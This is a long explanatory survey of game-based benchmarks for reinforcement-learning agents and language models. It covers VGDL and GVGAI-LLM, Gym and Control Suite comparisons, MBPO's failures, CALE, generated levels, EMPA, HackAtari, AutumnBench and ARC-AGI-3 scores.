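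The language models received the rules, the map, a key to its symbols and the available actions. They played each level ten times, with a limit of 100 moves. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, won every attempt at *Slidings*, a game about sliding boulders, and half its attempts at Sokoban. DeepSeek-R1, also from early 2025, won 91% of its attempts at *Slidings*, and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, won 74%. All the models did poorly on most of the other games, including one where the player only has to push and pull letters to spell "cat" or "act".

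These scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now. Earle and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test newer ones. Their method also put the models at a disadvantage, because a model had no record of its previous moves and could not undo a mistake. The limit on moves may have been too strict as well. When people played *Atlas Shrank* online, their successful solutions averaged about 99 moves. The team recorded only successes, so the human data does not show how often people failed.

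### VGDL games as text for language models

VGDL's designers had decided that programs should not see the rules of a game. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, reversed that decision to test how well language models can follow unfamiliar rules. Their benchmark uses 118 GVGAI games and sends the model a new prompt before every move. The prompt contains:

- the rules in English, with advice on strategy;
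- a numbered list of actions;
- a map made of text characters, with a key to what they mean;
- the player's position and the coordinates of the other objects.

The standard test gives the model nothing from earlier moves. Each prompt and answer takes about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), or 8,000 for a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

Translating the rules into English may introduce errors. In their example, Li and colleagues translate the line `avatar key > killSprite` to say that the key disappears when the avatar touches it. In VGDL, the effect applies to the first object, so this line would remove the avatar. Their sample prompt also describes gems as enemies to avoid, but its map lists diamonds and enemies separately. If the prompts in the experiments contained similar mistakes, those mistakes may have caused some of the models' failures.

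Besides the win rate and the reward, Li and colleagues measured the share of a model's moves that had an effect. They call this the *meaningful step ratio*. Walking into a wall does not count, and neither does stepping left and then straight back. *Step efficiency* measures how quickly a model wins:

step efficiency = 1 − (average steps in a win / steps in the longest run)

If a model takes 50 steps to win on average and the longest run on that level lasted 200, its efficiency is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. An overall score averages the win rate, the reward, the meaningful step ratio and a measure that favours shorter runs. This average can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.398 on Sokoban, which it never won, but only 0.349 on a game called *Surround*, which it won in every run.

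GPT-4o-mini played all 118 games and won about 10% of its runs. It never won on 477 of the 540 levels. Li and colleagues then tested nine models on six games, with five levels per game and five runs per level. The table shows some of the win rates from the 2026 revision of their paper, with the unweighted average of the six games in the last column.

| Player | Released | *Aliens* | *Boulder Dash* | *Escape* | Sokoban | Sokoban, human-made levels | *Zelda* | Average |
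|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 8% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 80% | 0% | 44% | 52% | 0% | 72% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 16% | 0% | 36% | 28% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2025 | 28% | 0% | 60% | 56% | 24% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 80% | 0% | 96% | 68% | 4% | 76% | 54% |
| PPO (trained on the games) | – | 64% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 0% | 8% | 16% |
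| OLETS (search) | – | 100% | 56% | 68% | 24% | 0% | 76% | 54% |

Li and colleagues conclude that search programs did best overall, but Gemini 3 Flash had the same average as OLETS, the best search program. Gemini had no forward model or practice, but it could read the rules. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only player to win more than 4% of the time on the human-made Sokoban levels, where all three search programs failed completely. No language model could beat *Boulder Dash*, which combines large maps, moving enemies and boulders that can trap a careless player.

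Models also improved very quickly. The best score in *Escape* rose from 12% for models released in 2024 to 96% for one released at the end of 2025. The paper has no results for models from 2026. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3, another set of unfamiliar games, rose steeply that year, so the table probably understates what current models would achieve.

### How the models fail

Many of the models' errors in GVGAI-LLM were spatial, such as confusing rows with columns, reversing up and down, or treating distant objects as neighbours. Models also walked repeatedly into a wall that separated them from a key. The longest run of moves without effect averaged 137 in games the models lost and 14 in games they won. Adding coordinates to the map raised GPT-4o-mini's win rate from 0 to 8% in *Aliens* and from 0 to 4% in *Escape*, but with only 25 runs per game, these gains could easily be due to chance.

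In some VGDL games, the engine replaces the `nokey` character with `withkey` when the player picks up a key. The prompt explained this, but one of the Gemini models still often responded as if the player had vanished. o3-mini understood the change from the same prompt. Some models also did nothing when they were near a useful object.

Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues studied the spatial errors with three small games of their own in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (July 2026). In the first, the player only has to walk through a maze to a door. The second adds a key, and the third has two coloured keys and matching doors. The model sees the map as a grid of words, such as "wall" and "floor". The team tested four very small versions of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from 2025, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters.

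The models won 33% of runs in the first game, 24% in the second and 17% in the third. Letting them reason before each answer raised the overall win rate from 8% to 43%, but also raised the average time per move from half a second to 86 seconds. Asking for ten moves at a time, instead of one, raised the win rate from 18% to 31% and reduced the time per move. Asking for several moves at once suits games in which only the player moves. If there were enemies, a ten-move plan could be out of date after the first move.

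In a separate test, the models had to give the player's coordinates. They were usually wrong, and the smallest model never got them right. But some of them could find their way through a maze, perhaps because that only requires knowing which neighbouring cells are free.

Three of the same researchers have also used VGDL in two other papers. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2026) used language models to infer the VGDL rules of nine games from examples of play. The inferred rules can be checked because the true rules are available as a short text. *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models* (Jiwatode, Rosenhahn and Dockhorn, 2026) presents a method for converting VGDL rules into equations that show what causes each change in a game. The researchers have not yet tested whether the equations help an agent to play.

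### Whether speed was the missing ingredient

GVGAI ran at 19 frames per second, which was far too slow for the experiments that RL researchers were running on Atari games. This is a good explanation for why they neglected GVGAI, but it does not explain why they neglected the whole family of description-language benchmarks. Griddly removed the speed problem in 2020, and MiniHack was faster than ALE in 2021, but Soemers and colleagues still described the use of such benchmarks as restricted in 2024. Researchers had also put up with slow experiments when they valued the results, such as training DQN on a single Atari game, which took about a week.

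The Reversi experiment suggests that further gains in speed may matter little. Once a simulator supplies data as fast as a neural network can process it, most of the remaining time is spent on the network's computation. Ludax and PuzzleJAX are also too recent for their speed to have had much effect on what researchers use.

The papers that introduced these systems mainly describe their makers' own work with them, so they are weak evidence of wider use. The Griddly paper lists eight works as examples of research with GVGAI, but each has a co-author who also helped to write the main GVGAI paper. Julian Togelius, who helped to design VGDL, is also a co-author of Ludax, PuzzleJAX and GVGAI-LLM. MiniHack came from a separate team, and the makers of Ludax cite it as a model for research on generalisation, but that is not evidence of use. PuzzleScript has by far the most outside users, but they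 are game designers.

The 2026 studies of language models are better evidence of outside use. The researchers work at Leibniz University Hannover and the University of Southern Denmark and reused part of GVGAI-LLM's prompt, although one of them, Alexander Dockhorn, has published with GVGAI's organisers before. Engine speed cannot have attracted them, because language models are much slower than the engine. Even at 19 frames per second, GVGAI takes about a twentieth of a second per frame, whereas the models in Li and colleagues' tests took between one second and nearly three minutes to choose a move.

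## How the choice of suite changes the verdict on an algorithm

OpenAI Gym and the Control Suite both have a task, simulated with MuJoCo, in which a one-legged body called Hopper must hop forward. A researcher who wants to show that an algorithm can control legged robots might pick either one. Voelcker and colleagues tested whether that choice matters. They started from the modest requirement that an algorithm that does well on one environment should also do well on others with a similar objective.

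### Two versions of the same task

The two Hoppers look alike but differ in several ways.

| | Gym | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Joints the agent controls | 3 | 4 (one more in the torso) |
| Reward per step | A bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small cost for using force | Between 0 and 1 |
| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode continues to 1,000 steps |

The last difference affects what the agent experiences. If an untrained agent always falls after 50 steps, 1,000 steps in Gym contain 20 attempts at hopping. In the Control Suite, they contain one attempt, followed by 950 steps on the ground with no reward.

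Voelcker and colleagues compared three algorithms that learn from reward, with 30 random seeds:

- **SAC** learns only from real experience.
- **MBPO** trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward. It uses them to generate short stretches of imagined experience, then trains SAC on a mixture of real and imagined steps.
- **ALM** learns a compressed representation of the state, a model that predicts how it will change, and a policy, all with a single objective.

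MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC on the Gym version but earned no reward on the Control Suite version, where SAC also struggled but learned something. A researcher would therefore recommend learning a model after testing only on Gym, but advise against it after testing only on the Control Suite.

### What early termination explains

Early termination could explain the difference between the suites, so Voelcker and colleagues also ran the algorithms on a Gym Hopper whose episodes continue after a fall. MBPO did badly on it, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. The lack of early termination therefore can't be the only cause of ALM's failure in the Control Suite, though it may be enough to make MBPO fail on the Hopper.

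The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, shows a different effect of termination. It ignores the environment's reward and tries to learn a set of distinct skills. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a skill number *z*. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the state *s* and guesses the number. The agent's reward is

log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*)

where *q* is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill and *p* is the probability of picking it by chance. With 20 skills, *p* = 0.05. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.5, the reward is log(0.5/0.05) = log 10 ≈ 2.3.

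DIAYN reported that the Gym Hopper learned a variety of moving skills. In the Control Suite, the Hopper moved straight into a pose and almost always held it for the rest of the episode. Holding a distinctive pose makes a skill easy for the discriminator to identify, and because the Control Suite doesn't end the episode after a fall, the agent can hold one while lying on the ground. In Gym, a fall would end the episode and cut off further reward. The comparison is qualitative, based on pictures of eight skills from one run, but the explanation follows directly from the reward. DIAYN's moving skills seem to depend on early termination, which its description as a general method leaves out.

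### The same failure on other bodies

Results on one simulated body could be a special case, so *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) extended the comparison to six Gym tasks and 15 Control Suite tasks. MBPO again did well across the Gym tasks, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil later counted seven Control Suite tasks on which it did no better than an untrained policy. ALM also failed on tasks that its underlying algorithm could learn without imagined experience.

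The pair tried 441 training runs with different settings on two of the tasks, and none gave consistently good results. They also found no single difference between the suites that explained all the results. For instance, MBPO did relatively well on the two-legged walker in both suites, although only the Gym version ends episodes early. The simulated bodies also differ in stiffness and damping, and Gym uses shorter simulation steps and a more accurate method of calculating motion.

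Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap was fundamental and that existing techniques could not close it. A year later, their paper *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) traced the failures to two choices in how MBPO trains its model and largely closed the gap.

MBPO's networks predict the change in state and the reward together, and training reduces the combined error. If the numbers describing the state are much larger than the reward, errors in the reward barely affect the total. Suppose, to simplify, that training uses squared errors, a joint's speed changes by 10 and the reward is 0.5. A 10% error in the speed change adds 1² = 1 to the total, while predicting a reward of 0 adds 0.5² = 0.25. On the humanoid's standing task, the model predicted rewards close to zero. Imagined steps made up 95% of the training data, so if the true reward was 0.8 and the model predicted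 0, the average reward in that data would be 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

The first repair was to rescale every quantity so that states and rewards counted equally. The second was to predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one, which made the model's predictions less uncertain. Neither repair was enough alone, but with both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks and kept its strong results in Gym.

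The repaired MBPO still failed two tasks, both using the Hopper. The readings from the Hopper's contact sensor jump when its foot touches the ground. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed those readings, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at standing but not at hopping, so the original Hopper result is still not fully explained.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for years. By late 2024, other papers had cited MBPO about 1,000 times, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two studies that reported testing it in the Control Suite. Long running times may have discouraged such tests. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimated that one of their experiments, on six tasks, would have taken 104 days on a single GPU with the original code, compared with about four days with their faster version.

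### Algorithms that do better in the Control Suite

These results show failures of particular algorithms, not of learned models in the Control Suite generally. Voelcker and colleagues point out that TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, does well on the suite's Hopper, and DreamerV3 is another successful model-based method there.

Voelcker and colleagues also chose only algorithms developed on Gym, partly because Gym was more popular and partly because code written for the Control Suite often cannot handle early termination. *TD-MPC2* (2023), for example, treats the problem as one that never ends. A planner built this way may count rewards predicted for the time after a fall, when the episode would already be over. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) adds a network output that predicts termination and gives less weight to rewards after a likely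 fall.

This choice of algorithms makes the comparison one-sided, because researchers tend to publish methods that work on the benchmark they used. In a more balanced test, *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compared five algorithms on both suites for a million simulation steps per task, with ten runs each. TD7 descends from DDPG, and MR.Q is the paper's own method, which learns to predict future states but does not plan. The table shows the results for hopping. The columns use different scales, so only the order within each is comparable.

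| Algorithm | Gym Hopper | Control Suite Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TD7 | 3,511 | 87 |
| PPO | 3,022 | 10 |
| MR.Q | 2,692 | 251 |
| DreamerV3 | 2,666 | 116 |
| TD-MPC2 | 2,081 | 425 |

TD-MPC2 came last in Gym and first in the Control Suite. TD7 did better than TD-MPC2 in Gym and worse in the Control Suite, and this reversal is well outside the margin of error, although the order of the bottom three algorithms in Gym is uncertain. Results also vary within a suite. On Gym's Humanoid task, TD-MPC2 scored 6,071 and PPO only 477.

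### How the action space divided the field

MBPO could run on both suites without much work, but many algorithms cannot easily move between Atari and simulated bodies. DQN and its successors need a finite list of actions, so researchers who improved them worked mainly on Atari, while those who developed actor-critic methods such as DDPG and SAC worked mainly on MuJoCo tasks. In *CALE*, Farebrother and Castro (2024) argue that this division has made it hard to compare the two families and has slowed the exchange of ideas between them. The division was never complete, since A3C and PPO can use finite or continuous actions.

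The two groups of researchers also came to use different settings. Fujimoto and colleagues compare Rainbow, a common choice for Atari, with TD3, an improved version of DDPG. TD3's learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's, and TD3 starts learning after 1,000 random steps instead of Rainbow's 20,000.

A design choice that helps on one suite can hurt on another. MR.Q normally learns to predict several steps ahead. When Fujimoto and colleagues had it predict only one step, its average score in Gym rose by 0.07, on a scale where TD3 scores 1. Its average score in Atari fell by 0.33, on a scale where the human reference scores 1.

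### Turning joystick positions into continuous actions

Farebrother and Castro wanted to test both families on the same games. Their Continuous Arcade Learning Environment (CALE), which is now part of the ALE software, replaces the 18 joystick actions with three numbers:

- *r*, between 0 and 1, is how far the player pushes the joystick from the centre;
- θ, between −π and π, is the direction;
- *f*, between 0 and 1, represents the fire button.

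The Atari console can still register only nine joystick positions, so CALE has to convert the numbers back. It calculates the horizontal and vertical positions,

*x* = *r* cos θ and *y* = *r* sin θ

and compares them with a threshold, τ. If *x* is above τ, the joystick is to the right, and if it is below −τ, it is to the left. The vertical position works the same way, and the button is down if *f* is above τ.

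If the agent pushes the joystick 0.8 of the way at 30 degrees above the horizontal, then *x* ≈ 0.69 and *y* = 0.4. With a threshold of τ = 0.3, the game registers up and right; with τ = 0.5, only right; and with τ = 0.9, nothing. Diagonal moves are impossible at τ = 0.9 because *x* and *y* cannot both exceed about 0.71. Agents scored worse at high thresholds, and Farebrother and Castro used 0.5 for their main experiments.

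CALE uses the same emulator, screen images and rewards as ALE, but its agents act by outputting continuous numbers. They can also trigger all 18 joystick actions in every game, even *Breakout*, where ALE normally offers only four. Converting the numbers into joystick actions makes some moves more likely than others. SAC's outputs start in the middle of their ranges, at *r* = 0.5 and θ = 0, which is at the threshold for moving right, so an untrained SAC agent moves right unusually often.

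### A continuous-control method on Atari

Farebrother and Castro trained SAC on 60 games with sticky actions and the standard 200 million frames. They averaged the middle half of the human-normalised scores so that a few extreme games would not dominate. SAC reached 0.4, where 1 is the human reference, and DQN scored far higher. In the shorter Atari 100k test, SAC also scored clearly lower than a version of Rainbow tuned for limited experience.

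SAC beat DQN in *Asteroids*, *Bowling* and *Centipede*, roughly matched it in *Pong* and *Boxing*, and lost in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. The number of available actions does not explain the pattern, since ALE offers six in each of *Bowling*, *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where the results differed.

Continuous actions were not SAC's main handicap either. In the 100k test, Farebrother and Castro also ran a version of SAC that chooses from ALE's ordinary list of actions, and it did even worse than the continuous version. They think a lack of tuning most likely explains SAC's low scores, because other researchers had adjusted DQN and Rainbow for Atari over many years, while nobody had tuned SAC for CALE. SAC also did noticeably better with an image-processing network designed for the Control Suite than with DQN's.

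Atari games also differ from the usual continuous-control tasks in ways unrelated to the joystick. Rewards are zero more often than in most of the Control Suite tasks that Farebrother and Castro examined, and objects can appear or vanish suddenly, whereas a simulated body mostly moves smoothly. So although SAC's success on simulated bodies did not carry over to Atari, the experiment does not show that actor-critic methods are worse at these games. It also included few continuous-control algorithms, and CALE does not yet simulate the paddle controllers that people used for *Pong* and *Breakout*.

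### Whether any two environments would differ

One could object that different environments naturally give different results, and the two Hoppers don't even have the same number of joints. Voelcker and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that such details should not matter so much to an algorithm that is supposed to be general. They contrast RL with image recognition, where classifiers kept roughly the same ranking on a new set of test pictures for ImageNet, a standard benchmark. However, the researchers who made that set copied the original selection process, so the two sets of pictures were much more alike than the two Hoppers are.

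The sceptic's reply is unconvincing because the algorithms ranked in a different order on the Control Suite, rather than all just scoring lower. For MBPO, much of the difference came from a fault in the algorithm that could be corrected without harming its results in Gym, so testing on a suite unlike Gym was useful.

The reply does weaken broad claims based on either case. "Similar objective" has no exact meaning, so nobody can say in advance how closely results on two environments should agree. Voelcker and colleagues accept this, and propose that researchers replace labels such as "legged robot" with measurable properties. One existing example is the *effective horizon*, which measures how hard it is to explore an environment. Until such measures are common, researchers who claim that one algorithm beats another need to name the suite, and success on Gym's bodies is weak evidence that an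 algorithm will succeed on the Control Suite's.

Measuring these properties alone would not show which of them makes an algorithm fail. The most informative experiments here changed one feature of an environment and kept the rest the same. Voelcker and colleagues removed early termination, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the contact sensor.

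## What can be tested when rules and levels can be changed

Description languages should make it easy to change one feature of an environment without changing the rest. Some researchers have used this to test whether trained agents can play newly generated levels, and others to test whether agents can work out varied rules. But researchers have also run similar tests on games written without a description language, which helps to show when such a language is necessary.

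### Training on generated levels

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on four GVGAI games. In *Zelda*, the player must find a key and leave through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. In *Frogs*, the player crosses roads and rivers, and in *Solarfox* and *Boulder Dash*, the player collects gems in dangerous surroundings.

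To add to each game's five human-made levels, the team wrote programs that generate more. The one for *Zelda* builds a maze, removes some of its walls at random, and then adds the player, the key, the door and some enemies. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the difficulty. The agents learned with A2C under one of four conditions:

- a single human-made level;
- four human-made levels, numbered 0 to 3;
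- a new generated level in every episode, at a fixed difficulty;
- a new generated level in every episode, with a difficulty that starts at 0, rises by 0.01 after each win and falls by 0.01 after each loss.

Under the last condition, the difficulty tends to rise only while the agents win more than half their games. The team had the resources to test all four conditions only in *Zelda*. The table shows average *Zelda* scores after 60 million steps, and an asterisk marks scores on levels the agent had trained on.

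| Training levels | Hard generated levels | Human-made level 0 | Human-made level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0.51 | 6.97* | −0.58 |
| Level 4 | 0.07 | −0.51 | 5.93* |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 2.37 | 6.95* | 1.91 |
| Generated, always hard | 3.56 | 2.40 | −0.62 |
| Generated, adjusted difficulty | 4.28 | 2.67 | 0.96 |
| Random play | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Highest possible score | 6.87 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

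Agents trained on one level did well on it but often did worse than random play on the others. Justesen and colleagues suggest that these agents had memorised sequences of actions. The scores show that the agents overfitted, but not how. The agents could also have learned reactions to what they saw that worked only in that level. Sticky actions would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations, as they did for Atari games.

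Training on generated levels helped agents most on other generated levels. On human-made level 4, agents trained on four human-made levels scored twice as much as those trained on an almost unlimited supply of generated levels, although neither group scored well.

The gap was larger in *Frogs*. Agents trained with adjusted difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated levels, while agents trained on hard levels from the start won none. Neither group won a human-made level. One of those levels has a river in the player's starting row, which the generator never produces, but the team could not fully explain the other failures. In *Solarfox*, by contrast, agents trained on hard generated levels also did fairly well on the human-made ones. A test on generated levels therefore measures generalisation only to the kinds of level the generator can make.

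### Learning the rules of a game

The rules stayed the same throughout those experiments. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents EMPA, an agent designed to learn the rules of a new game as quickly as people do. EMPA represents its beliefs about a game as a VGDL description.

EMPA looks for the description θ that best explains the states *s* it has seen and the actions *a* it has taken, using Bayes' rule:

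*p*(θ | *s*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*s* | θ, *a*) × *p*(θ)

The last term is the probability of the description before any evidence, which EMPA sets equal for all descriptions. The other term on the right is the probability of the observed states if the description were true. Suppose a block moves one cell to the right three times in a row. If it is a missile flying right, the probability of these moves is 1. If it moves at random, with a 1/5 chance each of staying still or moving in one of four directions, the probability is (1/5)³ = 1/125. EMPA would then assign the missile description 125 times the probability of the random one.

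To get more evidence, EMPA plans a route to a collision between two kinds of object it has not yet seen touch. It also plans how to win, using its most probable description of the game as a forward model. EMPA therefore builds its own forward model, whereas GVGAI's organisers supplied one to the planning programs.

Tsividis and colleagues started with 27 games, 17 of them from GVGAI, and changed the objects, their behaviour or the conditions for winning to make 90 games in all. They recruited 300 people, each of whom played six games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so players could not recognise a key or a monster by its shape. The team measured learning efficiency as

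(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps gets an efficiency score of 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was less than a hundredth as efficient as people in 67 games. In a variant of *Zelda* that requires three keys instead of one, people and EMPA could finish within 2,000 steps, while Double DQN took 800,000 to reach the third level and got no further.

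We can learn little from this comparison about how good Double DQN is. People usually finished a game within 1,000 steps, when deep RL agents are still acting at random. Tsividis and colleagues say they did not intend Double DQN as a serious rival model of human learning. EMPA also receives a list of objects and their positions, and searches only for rules that VGDL can express. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) lists this restriction as a weakness. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that their approach might not work as well in environments that its possible descriptions fit less closely.

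No person played more than one version of a game, so the study does not show how well someone who knows the original rules adapts to changed ones.

### Learning from play and advice

People also learn games from other people. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, extended this approach so that an agent could use written advice. Their agent keeps 20 candidate VGDL descriptions and judges each description *T* by both its experience *E* and the advice *L*:

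*P*(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ *P*(*E* | *T*) × *P*(*L* | *T*) × *P*(*T*)

The agent estimates *P*(*E* | *T*) by running each candidate description as a game and checking how often it produces the events that happened. It estimates *P*(*L* | *T*) by using a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, to predict how likely a player who believed the description would be to write that advice. If a player would be ten times as likely to write "avoid yellow" when yellow objects are deadly, the advice makes descriptions with that rule ten times as probable relative to the rest.

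The experiment used ten games and 120 people. Advice from an earlier human player reduced the median number of lives people needed from 4 to 2.25, and the number the agent needed from 2.5 to 1.25. Advice written by the agent helped people too. Advice helped people least in games that mainly require fast reactions.

Double DQN completed no levels within ten lives. LLaMA-3.1-70B, playing directly without the VGDL descriptions, never completed more than one level of a game. That model dates from 2024, so its result is a poor guide to how current language models would perform.

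### Checking what an agent has learned

A score can't show whether an agent lost because it misunderstood the game or because it planned badly. When both the game and the agent's beliefs are in VGDL, researchers can compare the two line by line. Suppose the game contains the line

`avatar yellow > killSprite`

but the agent has inferred

`yellow avatar > killSprite`

VGDL applies the effect to the object named first, so yellow objects kill the player in the real game, but the agent expects to destroy them. A researcher can see the mistake immediately and predict that the agent will walk into yellow objects.

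Researchers can also give the agent the true rules and see how well it plays. When Colas and colleagues did this, their agent completed most games within its first life. It therefore normally needed most of its extra lives because it had to discover the rules, not because it planned poorly.

Because the rules were known, the team could also check the human advice, and about 11% of the messages contained errors. In one game, a person and an agent who received a false warning about harmless green blocks avoided them for the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average.

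A game written in VGDL allows this kind of check only if researchers can also read the agent's beliefs directly. Double DQN played the same games as EMPA, but its beliefs, if it has any, are spread across the weights of a neural network, so researchers can only infer what such an agent has learned from how it behaves when something changes.

### Generated levels without a description language

The experiments with generated levels needed a level generator, but not a language for describing rules. OpenAI's Procgen has 16 games programmed directly in C++, each with its own level generator. In *Leveraging procedural generation to benchmark reinforcement learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a limited set of levels and tested them on others. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the ones they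 had trained on.

Even thousands of levels can share a feature that misleads an agent. In the Procgen game *CoinRun*, the player has to collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that had learned to go right would have received the same training reward as one that had learned to reach the coin. To tell them apart, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning*, had to change where the generator puts the coin, which they could do because Procgen's source code is public. With the coin moved, their trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

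### Changing Atari games through their memory

Atari games are harder to change because their source code is not public. HackAtari, a tool first presented in *HackAtari* (2024), changes them by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. It now has more than 224 variations of over 33 games and runs almost as fast as the original emulator.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain how this works in *Pong*. The computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed from a memory cell and, while the ball is travelling towards the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. The opponent stands still, but the ball behaves as before.

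An agent that follows the ball should be unaffected, but the agents' scores fell. Common methods for showing which parts of the screen influence a network had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

Most HackAtari variations are meant to make a game easier. In *Freeway*, for example, the cars stop moving, so the chicken can walk across the road. Blüml and colleagues tested agents that had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and every kind of agent scored lower overall on the variations. IMPALA handled the variations best among the agents that learned from images and stayed above the human reference on average, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games in the main comparison.

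Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image were unaffected by changes of colour, but most still performed worse when the gameplay changed. The best of them, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% of its score in nine of the 15 games.

People who tried the same 15 variations improved in 13 of them. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist* and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the variation has a different maze. But this comparison exaggerates the difference between people and agents, because people had already practised for up to half an hour and could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed. The drops in the agents' scores are still informative, since an agent that had learned to watch for cars should be able to cross an empty road or one where nothing moves.

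HackAtari shows that researchers can change the rules of a commercial game without rewriting it. They have to find the right memory cell for each change, much as Naddaf had to find the score, and some changes would be difficult to make this way. But they can test agents that others have already trained. Most of the agents in the 2025 study came from public collections, and no such collection would have existed for a newly written VGDL game.

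### AutumnBench: noticing that a rule has changed

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a benchmark that depends more directly on editable rules. It has 43 small grid worlds written in Autumn, a language for describing cause and effect on a two-dimensional grid. The worlds include arcade-style games, a simulation of plant growth and the strategy game Nim.

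A player first explores a world for as long as it likes, without any reward or goal, and can reset it at any time. The player then faces one of three tests:

- **Prediction.** The player watches a partly hidden sequence and chooses which of six pictures completes the final frame.
- **Planning.** The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.
- **Change detection.** One of the rules changes during play, and the player has to report when. A correct answer earns full marks, a late one earns partial credit, and an answer from before the change earns nothing.

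Formally, each test is a function

(*M*, ξ) ↦ (*M′*, *R*, *H*)

A function takes the original world *M* and some details ξ, such as when the rule changes, and returns a modified world *M′*, a method *R* for scoring the player, and a number of steps *H*. Warrier and colleagues chose Autumn partly because it makes these modified worlds easy to write.

They tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better than the models in every world and every kind of test. While exploring, about 12.5% of people's distinct actions were resets and about another 12.5% were waiting to see what would happen, whereas the two combined made up no more than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat part of what they had done before, which is a sensible way to test a hypothesis.

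The human score is hard to match because it is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had only one attempt. The models were also sensitive to the wording of their instructions, but people scored well above them under every wording the team tried. The study has no results for models from 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3: hidden games written in Python

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and the available actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. GVGAI-LLM, by contrast, gives models the rules in English.

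The games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) run on a custom Python engine and are not written in a description language. The paper reports that the developers built the engine after trying Unity, which they found too slow to work with. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

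Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind. In its earlier puzzle benchmarks, the public and hidden sets were alike, and the foundation believes that AI companies had trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not.

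A player who completes a level scores

(*h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and *a* is the number the player used. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The score for beating the person is capped, and later levels count for more.

The table shows how quickly scores on the hidden games rose. In the standard setup, a model can keep only the notes it writes in its replies from one move to the next. A provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and compresses the history when it gets too long.

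| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. The GPT-5.5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reported the 7.8% score for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI thought was misleadingly low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its history.

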